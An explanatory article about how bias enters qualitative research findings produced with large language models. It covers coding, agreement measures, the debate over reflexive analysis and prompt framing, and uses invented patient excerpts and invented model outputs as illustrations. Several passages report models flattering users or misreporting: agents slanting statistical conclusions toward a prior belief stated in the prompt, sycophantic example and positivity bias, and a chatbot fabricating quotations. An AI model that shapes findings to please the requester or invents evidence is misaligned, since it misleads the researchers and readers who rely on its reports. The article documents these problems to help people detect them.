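# Bias in qualitative findings produced with large language models: how it arises and how to detect it

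## How language models are used in qualitative analysis, and what bias means there

Qualitative analysis is the study of text such as interview transcripts, open survey answers, letters to a public consultation and field notes. The analyst reads the material, marks what each passage is about and identifies patterns of meaning across it. This is slow. Ernst and Treude (2026), in *GenAI Is No Silver Bullet for Qualitative Research in Software Engineering*, estimate that one researcher's 58 hour-long interviews came to over a thousand pages of transcript, all of which needed correcting and repeated analysis. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers have been using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for parts of this work.

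### One passage, analysed twice

Suppose a health service interviews forty patients about its switch to video appointments. One of them (the passage is invented) says:

> "It saves me the bus fare, and I don't lose a shift. But my daughter has to set it up, so she's sitting there, and there are things I don't bring up with the doctor any more."

A human analyst might attach four short labels: *saves travel cost*, *keeps working hours*, *needs relative to connect*, *holds back from doctor*. Each label is a code, and the list of codes with their definitions is the codebook. After some more interviews, the analyst notices that *needs relative to connect* and *holds back from doctor* often appear together. The analyst groups them into a theme, which is a pattern of meaning across many passages. Here the theme might be "patients lose privacy when they get help with the technology". In the final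 report, the analyst states the theme, describes how it appeared in the interviews and quotes one or two patients.

That analyst developed the codes from the material, which is inductive coding. If the health service had supplied a fixed codebook (cost, convenience, technical problems, privacy) and the analyst had only decided which entries applied, the coding would have been deductive. Many projects mix the two. Ernst and Treude stress that, besides labelling, analysts compare cases and revise their concepts as they go, and that a single interview that doesn't fit can expose a mistaken explanation.

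A model given the same forty transcripts might return the codes *cost savings*, *convenience*, *digital literacy barrier* and *family support*, the themes "benefits of remote care" and "barriers to digital access", and this sentence for the report: "Patients valued the convenience of video appointments, though some relied on family support to use them." All of that has some basis in the passage. But it omits the patient's silence in front of the doctor, and it counts the daughter, who was the reason for that silence, as a support. This output is invented, and only shows what kind of loss to look for. A good current model may well catch the privacy point, though a tired human may miss it.

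Real projects usually split the work into steps. In *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Bai and Finkelstein (2026) analyzed interviews with patients from three health studies in three stages. First, the model extracted codes from a transcript, each with a name of at most ten words, a description of about eighty words and the number of the interview question that supported it. It then merged overlapping codes in a new conversation and sorted the merged codes into themes in another, assigning each code to exactly one theme. Allowing only one theme per code keeps the output tidy, but it would force a choice about the daughter, who belongs under both "support" and "privacy".

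### Training and prompting

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous text collection, much of it from the internet. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, over billions or trillions of examples. People then rate or compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers also train recent models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, but interview interpretation rarely has a checkable answer. A model's tendencies in interpreting a transcript therefore come largely from the interpretations that were common in its training text and the style of answer that raters liked, neither of which has any special connection to the forty patients.

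A prompt is all the text a user gives the model, including both instructions and material. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) describe a coding prompt with five parts: the research context, the source of the data, the coding task, the criteria for a good code and the output format. Their example came from a study of how software engineers learn by observing others. One engineer had said of a manager, "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine." GPT-4 returned the codes "recognition of false empathy" and "observation of inauthentic managerial behavior", with the justification that the engineer was learning from the manager's lack of authenticity. The excerpt contains nothing about learning, and that idea came from the study's context, which the researchers had put in the prompt. They then reviewed every code by hand, merging some and discarding those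 that oversimplified what people had said.

### How common this is

General AI use is common among researchers. In APPAM's *2026 AI Survey* (2026), run by the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, more than 80% of the 322 respondents used general-purpose AI assistants, and nearly two-thirds used them at least weekly. It is much harder to establish how many researchers use them to analyse interviews. Ernst and Treude searched the 2025 proceedings of three computing conferences. At CSCW, which covers computer-supported cooperative work, 7 of 209 papers with qualitative coding substantively reported using generative AI for the analysis, and none did at the other two conferences. They warn against using these counts to estimate how common the practice is. Popular coding packages such as ATLAS.ti and MAXQDA now have built-in AI features, so some papers that name only their software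 may have used AI for coding without reporting it.

The largest projects would be almost impossible to do by hand. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of the company's model Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 70 languages in December 2025. Claude-powered classifiers then sorted the interviews into categories.

### Two meanings of bias

Bias can mean differential error, meaning coding error whose rate or direction varies with the characteristics of the people who spoke. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) use this definition in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, a study of interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. They compared the models' codes with those of trained sociologists and found that the models' mistakes were "not random with respect to the characteristics" of the interviewees. The models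 date from 2023, so the result is little evidence of how often a current model errs, but the definition applies to any model. To count errors and compare them between groups, researchers need a reference coding, which is human coding that they treat, rightly or wrongly, as the standard.

Bias can also mean a slant in which readings get chosen, even where no single reading is correct. *Family support* and *loss of privacy* are both defensible codes for the daughter. But if a model picks "support" in interview after interview whenever the prompt leaves the question open, the findings will consistently slant toward support. A model's default interpretation is the reading or category it gives when nothing in the prompt asks for another.

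Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, looked for defaults of this kind in model summaries of life-story interviews. They point out that anyone or any program writing a summary has to choose what to include and how to word it. Social scientists handle this through positionality, the idea that an interpreter's background and standpoint shape what they see in the material, and many papers include a statement of the researchers' own positionality. A model has no life history to put in such a statement. In one interview, a man described early academic success and then a slide into addiction connected to family circumstances. The model's summary left out the success and the transition, and stated that his entire life had revolved around addiction.

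That summary is arguably wrong rather than slanted, though the two are not always easy to tell apart. Anthropic's survey offers a clearer example of slant. Its classifiers assigned each person one main hope for AI, but could assign several concerns. Some people first said they wanted help with email, then explained, when the interviewer asked why, that they wanted more time with their families. "Professional excellence" and "time freedom" both fit such a person, but the classifier could choose only one. The survey's main finding, the share of people under each heading, therefore depends partly on how the classifier handles such cases.

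### Why it matters where the errors fall

An example shows why differential error needs its own term. Suppose the health service interviews 100 older and 100 younger patients, and in the reference coding, 40 of the older patients and 30 of the younger are coded *holds back from doctor*.

| Coding | Older patients | Younger patients | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference coding | 40 | 30 | Older patients hold back more, by 10 |
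| Model with equal error rates | 38 | 31 | Older patients hold back more, by 7 |
| Model that misses more older patients | 24 | 27 | Younger patients hold back more, by 3 |

The model with equal error rates misses a fifth of the true cases in each group and wrongly adds the code to a tenth of everyone else. It therefore codes 32 + 6 = 38 older patients and 24 + 7 = 31 younger ones. The gap shrinks from 10 to 7, but older patients still have the higher count. In general, equal error rates multiply the gap by the share of true cases found plus the share of non-cases correctly left uncoded, minus one. Here that is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7.

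The other model never adds the code where it doesn't apply, but it misses 40% of the true cases among older patients, perhaps because they put the matter more indirectly, and 10% among younger ones. This reverses the finding. If the true figure had been 30 for both groups, the same model would have produced 18 for older patients and 27 for younger ones, a difference caused entirely by coding error.

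Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem, which they call misclassification. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that misclassifying people's exposure at equal rates usually pulls an estimated effect towards zero, with some exceptions. Unequal rates can push the estimate in either direction. One case simulated in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* had detection rates of 97.5% in one group and 92.5% in the other. The estimated odds ratio, which expresses the vaccine's effect, was 9% too high when detection was better among the vaccinated and 4% too low when it was better among the unvaccinated.

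### Measures of agreement

Studies of model coding report a handful of standard measures, which a small example can illustrate. A person and a model separately decide whether a code applies to each of ten passages. The person applies it to four passages and the model to five, with three in common. The model therefore has three hits, two false additions and one miss. Neither coder applies the code to the other four passages.

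| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the model's assignments that match the person's | 3 / 5 | 0.60 |
| Recall | Share of the person's assignments that the model found | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |
| F1 score | Precision and recall combined (their harmonic mean) | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would give | (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) | 0.40 |
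| Jaccard similarity | Passages both coded, out of those either coded | 3 / 6 | 0.50 |

Kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. Here the person and the model agree on seven passages of ten, but because the person assigns the code 40% of the time and the model 50%, they would agree on half the passages by chance (0.4 × 0.5 for "yes" plus 0.6 × 0.5 for "no"). Kappa is the same whichever coder is taken as correct, whereas precision and recall take the person as correct and would swap values if the model became the standard. The model also over-codes mildly, meaning that it assigns the code more often than the person does.

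None of these numbers shows whose passages the model got wrong. If all three errors fell on older patients, every figure in the table would stay the same. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) says that reporting error rates through measures such as F1 provides "little safeguard against misclassification bias". To see where the errors fall, a researcher has to calculate the measures separately for each group.

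Inductive themes are harder to score because coders don't work from a fixed list. *Thematic Analysis of Unstructured Clinical Transcripts with Large Language Models* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 studies, 64% of them inductive, and found no accepted standard for evaluation. One model theme may correspond to several human themes, and some human themes may have no counterpart. Many researchers instead measure similarity of wording or meaning. Bai and Finkelstein converted themes into numerical representations and compared them by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. The best results for Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 0.89. That is a close match overall, but a human theme can still be poorly matched when the average is that high.

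Agreement also varies with the kind of theme. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues reviewed 42 studies and report agreement often above 80% for descriptive themes but around 30% for culturally nuanced ones. The low figure should carry limited weight because it matches the result of a single study they cite, which tested GPT-4 on Japanese interviews.

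### Why a researcher may not notice

A slanted theme is usually harder to spot than a bad transcription, because the model's prose is fluent whether or not the theme reflects what the patient meant, and "barriers to digital access" is a theme readers expect in a study of video appointments. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, found the same problem with other material. Models often gave a familiar interpretation without attending closely to the wording, and committed to one reading where the text allowed two. The assessors worked from prepared answers that listed the details a response needed to cover, which a researcher with forty new transcripts does not have.

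Omissions are the hardest bias to see. A model's output has no record of the themes it could have produced but didn't, and Bai and Finkelstein warn that less frequent but clinically meaningful concerns may disappear in this way when a model compresses the data too far. Human analysts don't record the themes they miss either, but they have normally read the transcripts and may remember details such as a woman's daughter sitting there during the interview. Yi and colleagues rightly regard full transcript review as a severe limit on scale, but it is also how a researcher would find out that a theme is missing.

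## Deciding whether to give the analysis to a model

The case for using a model is stronger with four thousand open survey answers than with the health service's forty transcripts, which one person could read in a couple of weeks. The decision also depends on whether careful analysts should be expected to reach the same answer. Two of them counting how many patients mention the bus fare should get roughly the same number, but if they were describing how a relative's presence in the room affects a patient's candour, they may well write different accounts, and both could be good.

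Researchers who do the second kind of work often use reflexive thematic analysis, developed by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke. It treats the researcher's own interpretation as the method rather than a source of error. In a 2023 article that Glessmer (2026) quotes on her blog, Braun and Clarke call researcher subjectivity "a resource for research" and "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate". If they are right, precision and recall don't apply to this kind of study, because there is no reference coding to compare a model's coding against. A slant in the interpretation still matters, but the researcher deals with it by examining it and disclosing it to readers.

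### The open letter

Braun and Clarke are also lead authors on the best-known statement against using AI for such work, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025). In it, 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries argue that reflexive approaches require "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", so generative AI is "not methodologically congruent" with them. They make three separate arguments, about meaning, standpoint and harm.

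The signatories describe generative AI as statistical prediction "without any understanding of the world, or the meaning of the language". That wording comes from a passage quoted by their opponent De Paoli (2025) in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, the most detailed reply. A model might return the code *loss of privacy* for the patient whose daughter sets up the video call. To the signatories, producing that label is different from understanding what it is like to sit beside your daughter and leave something unsaid.

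The standpoint argument is that only a human can do reflexive analysis, so AI is inappropriate in every phase of it, including initial coding. A nurse who has run video clinics and a sociologist who looks after an elderly parent would notice different things in the same transcript, and each could explain why. Those explanations are part of the analysis, and a model cannot provide them.

The argument about harm concerns the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for AI companies. The signatories acknowledge, in a passage quoted in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026), that this objection is more ethical than methodological. They still call the three points "interconnected", presumably because the harm is harder to justify if the tool can't do the job.

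The scope of the letter's objection is disputed. The abstract applies it only to reflexive approaches, but De Paoli points to another line, "Qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice", which would cover all qualitative work, from analysing life histories to sorting customer complaints. The standpoint argument supports only the narrower claim, since counting bus fares doesn't require a positioned researcher.

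### Which arguments depend on what models can do

The argument about meaning combines two claims. The first is a prediction that a program without understanding will produce poor analysis. The second is that a theme, however good it looks, is not a reflexive analysis unless a person came to understand something by making it. Experiments can provide evidence about the first claim but not the second.

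Tanisha Jowsey, the letter's lead author, and colleagues had already tested the prediction in a paper with "Frankenstein" in its title. They gave Microsoft's Copilot chatbot five open datasets and compared its output with the published analyses. De Paoli examines one of the five in detail, a study of parents with traits of borderline personality disorder that drew on 12 parents and 21 practitioners. Jowsey's team gave Copilot all the transcripts at once, with one long prompt asking for every step of a thematic analysis. Copilot returned eight themes about the parents and none about the practitioners. It fabricated seven of its eight quotations and altered the wording of the other.

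De Paoli then analysed the same material with GPT-4o, one interview at a time, with separate prompts for coding, merging duplicate codes and building themes. This produced eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners. He traced all 21 quotations in a sample to the transcripts. The Copilot result is therefore weak evidence of what models can do when someone sets up the task sensibly. But De Paoli changed the model as well as the procedure, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

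De Paoli's own results also need more scrutiny than he gives them. Four of the 21 quotations had words missing. In one, a practitioner complained that the group therapy programme never had any childcare, called childcare "a basic", and then said "we need to be able to provide". The model's version reads "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide", which could easily mean that nobody needs childcare. De Paoli regards this as the sort of tightening that authors do when they write up results. Under the Copilot study's categories it would count as a modified quotation, and the change damages the meaning. He also matched the themes himself, mostly from their labels. He paired the original theme "lack of insight" with "professional support challenges", which is generous, and found no counterpart in his two lists for "connection through shared understanding". He doesn't think the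 model did better than the original researchers, and he concludes only that a "good enough" analysis remains possible.

Part of the prediction concerns latent meaning, the meaning beneath what a person literally says. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) found that expert evaluators preferred the models' codes to human ones 61% of the time in blind comparisons, but that the models missed latent interpretations. The coding prompt asked for "semantic" coding, which focuses on surface content, so the instruction may explain some of the shortfall. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

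De Paoli quotes Nguyen and Welch, who wrote in 2025 that the limitations follow from the models' basic architecture and that neither better prompts nor larger models can remove them. A single badly designed test of a 2024 chatbot is weak support for such a strong forecast. Other critics object that nobody can see how a model reaches its output. De Paoli replies that people trust aeroplanes without understanding them. But passengers can rely on a long public record of flights and crashes, whereas a wrong theme in an interview study rarely comes to light.

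The standpoint argument would apply even to a much more capable model, because it still wouldn't be a person with a place in the world who can answer for an interpretation. Researchers can describe a model's slant from outside, as Subbiah and colleagues do with positionality portraits, but describing a tool doesn't make it a researcher. De Paoli responds by treating the human and the model as one hybrid system and asking whether its results come close enough to a human analyst's. The human in that system could supply the reflexivity. In his own rerun, however, the reflexivity he reports consists of matters such as choosing stable output settings and reusing scripts he knew well. This is useful documentation, but it doesn't show how his background shaped his interpretation of these parents.

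So the replies do not refute the standpoint argument, at least for anyone who accepts the aims of the reflexive method. The argument rules out a model taking the researcher's place. It is much less clear that it rules out a researcher consulting one, and several replies focus on this second question. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' concerns about meaning, reflexivity, bias and the environment but rejects a blanket ban. She would separate AI-led from human-led analysis and ask who has the authority to decide what the findings are. *Uses and Misuses of Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* similarly distinguishes amplifying an analyst's capacity from substituting for it.

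The harm argument, too, is independent of the quality of the analysis. It depends on energy use, working conditions and what the researcher would otherwise have done, and it applies equally to machine transcription or codebook work. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*, another reply, points out that many models are open and can run locally. Running a model locally gives the researcher more control over the computing but doesn't help the workers who have already filtered the training data. Greenhalgh would address these harms through governance. A researcher can reasonably give them more weight in a study of forty interviews, which somebody should read anyway, than in one that would be impossible without a model.

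### Human analysts are partial too

A common reply is that human analysis isn't neutral either. *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) describes a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's group discussions. The researchers estimated that two assistants would have needed most of an academic year to analyse them by hand, and that fatigue and selective attention would have affected their work. Goh has a commercial interest in this argument because he runs a company that sells AI analysis to qualitative researchers, but the point about fatigue is sound. De Paoli adds that the Copilot study also found fabricated quotations in some of the published human analyses.

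This is a good argument against treating human coding as an impartial standard. It is weak against Braun and Clarke, who assume that analysts are partial and ask them to work with their partiality. But fatigue is different from standpoint. A positionality statement can explain why a former nurse noticed the silence in front of the doctor, but it doesn't make up for the two hundred pages she skimmed. The signatories need to address fatigue when the dataset is long, and their claim that only a human can do the analysis doesn't address it.

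Studies that use the same model may also share one default interpretation, whereas different human analysts bring different habits. When the findings of those studies agree, readers could mistake the model's habit for independent confirmation.

### The model as a second reader

The most promising reply is to have the researcher do the analysis and then use the model to look for what the researcher may have missed. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* mentions alternative readings and negative cases (cases that don't fit the explanation). In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) likewise argue for engaging critically with generative AI rather than rejecting it outright.

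In *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025), GPT, Gemini and Claude models each analysed material that human researchers had already sorted into 12 themes. Claude's themes covered seven of the 12, Gemini's five and GPT's none. Each model also proposed a theme that was absent from the original analysis and that the original researchers judged insightful: distress in the body (Claude), a yearning for normalcy (Gemini) and fragile moments of coherence (GPT). GPT would therefore have been useless as a replacement for the researchers but still contributed something as a second reader. However, three new themes are not many, and a fresh human reader might have found as much.

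In Goh's example from the classroom study, the model classified a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, whereas the human analysts had dismissed it. The researchers then re-examined their own idea of what counts as reasoning, and according to Goh, the human analysts had been wrong.

A challenge like this only helps if the researcher is willing to change their mind sometimes. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), a researcher changed the model's code "valuing comfort in one's specialization" to "insisting on preferred area of specialization", because the participant was making a demand and the model's wording softened it. That looks like an improvement, but the study also consistently upheld human codes wherever they conflicted with the model's. This policy keeps authority with the researcher, but it also discards the cases in which the model's code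 captured something the researcher had missed.

The order in which the analyst and the model work also matters. An analyst who sees the model's themes before reading the transcripts is susceptible to anchoring, the tendency of reviewers to stay close to an answer they have already seen. The analyst might then change very little, even with full authority over the findings. Reading and coding the transcripts before consulting the model at least leaves a record of what the analyst thought unaided.

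### Codebooks and large descriptive projects

Much qualitative analysis isn't reflexive, and the letter's main arguments have little force there. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) is a recent example. Its researchers asked students what they liked about AI learning aids. One researcher read 200 random responses and listed six themes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read all the responses and independently listed six, and the two lists together contained only seven distinct themes. The model then labelled every response. On a random sample of 200, it agreed with a human on 95.9% of labelling decisions. For a second set of answers, about dislikes and improvements, there were ten themes and agreement was 95.8%.

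That level of agreement is probably good enough for a descriptive summary of student opinion, which doesn't seem to depend on any particular person's standpoint. But the percentage is less impressive than it looks, because most themes don't apply to most responses. If each decision was a yes or no for one theme on one response, the first check had 1,400 decisions and about 57 disagreements. If a typical response touched just one of the seven themes, a coder who never applied any theme would still agree with the human 86% of the time. The overall figure also doesn't show where the 57 disagreements fell.

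Agreement figures don't show whether a model is suited to reflexive analysis. To rebut the letter, Goh cites 96% agreement with expert analysts in the classroom study and 92% in a review of 298 reports for United Nations agencies. A reader commenting under his article objected, correctly, that agreement between coders isn't the test of good reflexive analysis. The two figures support using models where a shared standard exists, a use the letter's abstract doesn't dispute.

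### What journals allow

Journals that have addressed the question are generally open to AI. *Our framework for responsible AI use in research and reviewing*, from *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*, allows authors to use AI to code data and identify themes in large datasets, provided they evaluate the output independently and stay in direct contact with their primary sources. *Qualitative Inquiry*, which published the open letter, has since published replies to it, including one by Friese and colleagues and *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The *International Journal of Qualitative Methods* has devoted a special collection to AI. Its introduction, Eryaman's *The evolving landscape of qualitative research* (2025), presents AI as an opportunity for scale that raises critical questions about integrity and the researcher's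 role. In sociology, *Qualitative Research in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* lists "technological rejection" as one of five current approaches to computers in qualitative work, alongside streamlining workflows and scaling up projects.

Four editorial authors examined six years of submissions and reviews at *Organization Science* for AI-written text. One of them reports in OMT's *Organization Science Editorial on AI in the Review Process*, a notice to management scholars, that AI use appeared to be producing more papers but not better ones. The four use AI in their own work and made no normative judgement about it. Their findings concern writing, which is a separate matter from interpreting interviews. Murray, one of the four, addressed qualitative research specifically in an October 2026 editorial, *Qualitative Research in the Age of AI: Considerations, Critiques, and Craft*.

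### What bias would mean in each kind of analysis

An editor's permission doesn't tell a researcher what to check. That depends on what would make the result biased.

| Type of analysis | What a biased result would be | What a researcher can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | A reading the researcher took over from the model without working it through, or a slant nobody examined | Whether the researcher read and coded first; what changed after seeing the model's output; whether negative cases fit |
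| Inductive, descriptive | Themes that follow the model's defaults and leave out patterns present in the material | Which human themes the model missed, which it added, and whether the transcripts support them |
| Codebook-based | Errors that fall more heavily on some groups of speakers | Precision and recall for each group, against a reference coding |
| Large-scale description | Wrong proportions, or views missing from the list | A random sample coded by hand, with results for each theme and group |

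For inductive themes, Yi and colleagues propose pairing each human theme with its closest model theme and then calculating coverage, redundancy and novelty. Coverage is the share of human themes with a sufficiently similar partner, redundancy is how much the model's themes resemble one another, and novelty is the share of model themes with no human partner. In the borderline personality study, the original researchers judged that Claude covered 7 of the 12 human themes (58%). Novelty is harder to interpret because an unmatched theme could be made up or a real pattern that the human analysts missed, so someone has to check it against the transcripts.

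Reflexive work has no equivalent score, and even if it did, a high score wouldn't show that the researcher had done any interpreting. Readers can still ask for the coding notes from before the model was used, and for an example of an interpretation that the researcher changed or defended afterwards.

Many projects combine these types, and the health service could too. A person might interpret the forty interviews and write a codebook from them, and a model could then apply it to the four thousand survey answers. The codebook would include *Holds back from doctor*, because someone had noticed the daughter. If the model wrote the codebook from the survey answers alone, that code might never appear, and the model's labelling could score 96% on a check without anyone learning that the code was missing.

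## Framing the question and the prompt

The wording of the health service's request affects the model's answer. People answer the same question differently depending on whether it is put in positive or negative terms, which psychologists call a framing effect. *DeFrame* (2026) reports that framing also affects language models, enough to change how biased they look on a test.

*FramingQA* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to classify a message from someone who wanted to file a legal action over a shop that had closed. The model correctly answered yes to "Is this a courts question?", but it also answered yes to "This is not a courts question, correct?" It gave the same contradictory answers about "consumer", which was the wrong category. One example can't show how often this happens, but deductive coding consists of thousands of such yes-or-no decisions, and a model that tends to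 agree with the question would apply codes too often.

*Prompt Engineering for Large Language Model-assisted Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2025) lists an assigned role, the research question, background on the study, the type of data and the format of the answer as parts of a prompt for inductive work. Any of these can bias the analysis.

### One answer under three prompts

Suppose another of the health service's patients (also invented) says:

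> "The first two times I couldn't get any sound, so the doctor just rang me. Then next door's lad showed me what to press, and now I set it up for his gran. I still go in for my feet, mind. You can't see a foot properly on a screen."

Here is what a model might return under three prompts. The outputs are invented too.

| Prompt | Codes | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| What does this patient say about video appointments? | *early sound problems*; *doctor phoned instead*; *neighbour taught him*; *sets it up for someone else*; *goes in for foot checks* | The patient had trouble at first, learned with a neighbour's help and still attends in person for his feet. |
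| What barriers to video appointments does this patient face? | *technical failure*; *reliance on others*; *unsuitable for physical examination* | Technical problems, reliance on a neighbour and the limits of remote examination restrict his use of video. |
| How does this patient show resilience in using video appointments? | *persistence*; *learning new skills*; *supporting others* | He overcame early difficulties, mastered the technology and now helps others. |

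Every code has some basis in the answer, but the neighbour's help is coded as *reliance on others* under the barriers prompt and as part of *learning new skills* under the resilience prompt. The resilience version leaves out his feet, and the barriers version leaves out that he now sets up video for somebody else, which is the best evidence that his technical problem is over. Even the neutral prompt has a frame, since it is about video, and a patient who would happily do everything by phone might get only one minor code for saying so.

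This bias does more damage when researchers count the results. If the health service ran the barriers prompt on all forty interviews, it would probably get barriers from nearly every patient, and the finding that "most patients face barriers" would largely reflect the prompt. A prompt used for counting has to allow "none" as an answer.

### The research question and the study's aims

A research question narrows the output by defining what is relevant. Martinez Montes and colleagues instructed models to derive themes that directly addressed their research question. That is reasonable, but it leaves out anything unexpected in the interviews that doesn't fit the question. Background on a study's aims can have the same effect less visibly. For example, GPT-4 described a complaint about a manager's false empathy as learning because the study was about learning.

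No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given a model the same interviews with different hypotheses or research questions and measured how the themes changed. The closest evidence comes from statistics. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave AI agents survey and health datasets and a question about each, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Apart from a short paragraph stating a prior belief, every agent got the same instruction, to analyse the data "rigorously using your best statistical judgment". Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

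Agents with a pro-immigration paragraph in their prompt tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, and agents with an anti-immigration paragraph tended to report the opposite. The gap between their findings was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views on the same question. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they checked.

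The agents' working notes show how this happened. Two agents got nearly identical, slightly negative estimates. One recorded its estimates as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the other attributed its estimates to differences between countries and changed the method. Qualitative analysis leaves the same kind of room for interpretation, and an analyst has no standard error for judging when an interpretation has gone too far. The effect on themes could therefore be at least as large, but that is a guess. It probably also varies with the material. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) likewise found that assigned personas changed AI analysts' conclusions, but much less clearly on one of its three datasets.

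*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) gave a model finished statistical summaries, so it did not have to search for results, and varied only the request. There were four sets of results: a real effect, an apparent effect explained by something else, a solid null result and a study too small to tell. Each was paired with four requests (neutral, honest, brutally critical and eager for significance), with 30 responses for each combination. Another model compared each response with the correct interpretation.

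| Request | Responses with a wrong conclusion (of 120) | Where the errors fell |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | Study too small to tell |
| Completely honest | 4 | Study too small to tell |
| Brutally critical | 52 | Real effect (29), study too small to tell (21), solid null (2) |
| Eager for significance | 31 | Study too small to tell (30), real effect (1) |

No request told the model to say anything false. Asking for complete honesty did no better than asking neutrally. The errors didn't always go the way the user wanted. When prompted to find good news in the study that was too small, the model usually didn't claim an effect, but it called the result a clean null, which the data couldn't support either. So an analyst can't correct for an optimistic prompt by assuming it produced an optimistic error. The framing changed the tone far more widely than the conclusions. Under the critical request,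 at least 83% of responses to each type of result had a slanted tone, including the type for which the model never got the conclusion wrong.

Slanted tone is a particular risk when the prompt mentions what an organisation hopes to find. Analysts can use the definition in *JANUS* (2026), a test of how stated goals distort factual writing. Under this definition, a sentence favours the goal if it amplifies good news, softens bad news, adds reassurance or hedges adverse evidence, compared with a neutral statement of the same fact. If the health service's prompt had mentioned plans to expand video, "some patients continue to value in-person care for certain needs" would be a soft way to report that a doctor can't examine a foot on a screen.

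### Examples, and the pull towards good news

Researchers put examples in prompts, as in codebooks, to show what a definition covers. The best account of what can go wrong comes from a study of diabetes care, *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues, 2026). The team worked with 167 interviews, about 1.3 million words in total, from 12 federally qualified health centers, which are community clinics in the United States. They wanted to know how each clinic's practices compared with a planned programme for improving care, and had a codebook of 19 broad codes such as transportation accessibility and team-based care.

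The team used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When given a whole interview and a code definition, it produced vague answers that missed relevant material. For half the clinics, the combined transcripts were also too long for the model to process at once, a limit that several newer models have largely removed. The team therefore split the codes into 177 sub-questions, an average of nine per code. For each sub-question, a search program found passages with a similar meaning, and GPT-4o answered from those passages in three to five points, each with a quotation. A script then checked the quotations against the transcripts.

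Some sub-questions included examples of what the researchers expected to find. GPT-4o's answers kept too close to these examples, whereas a human coder can read an example and still notice something different. The team called this example bias and attributed it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, though they didn't test that explanation. To address it, they asked each of these questions twice, with and without the examples. Deleting the examples entirely would have discarded some of the researchers' knowledge. One researcher, for instance, had coded staff working together on health education as team-based care, although the definition didn't mention education.

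The answers also focused on what the clinics were doing well and under-reported barriers, which the team called positivity bias. The team paired each sub-question with a second one about challenges and barriers on the same topic, much as qualitative researchers look for negative cases.

Both remedies make sense and take little effort, but Ronaghi and colleagues observed the two biases while developing their method and don't report how often either occurs or how many points the extra questions added. The remedy for positivity bias is also limited because a question about barriers favors negative findings. The pair of questions therefore covers good and bad news better but can't show how common each is.

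The team tested the whole method on six interviews and four codes before using it on the rest. The human and model analyses differed about as much as two researchers' might. On the relationship between patients and staff, the human wrote more about how people treated each other and the model more about structures and procedures. The model also overgeneralised, treating one person's remark as true of the whole clinic. The researchers ended up using the model's points mainly to locate quotations, and often went back to the transcripts. This still saved a lot of time, since they estimated that coding everything by hand at the speed of their trial would have taken one person 93 working weeks.

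### Roles and attitudes

Many guides recommend opening a prompt with a role, such as "You are an experienced qualitative researcher". In principle, a role narrows the output to that person's usual concerns, so a model cast as a doctor might emphasise the foot and one cast as a social worker might emphasise the neighbour. Published tests of role prompts mostly found small effects, but they don't quite measure this narrowing.

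*Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of them, with 77,273 coding decisions. Six open models applied eight codes to 579 segments of online maths tutoring. In each run, two copies of a model coded a segment and discussed any disagreement, and a third copy decided if they still disagreed. The researchers gave the first two copies bold, empathetic or balanced personalities, in matching or mixed pairs. They also varied temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

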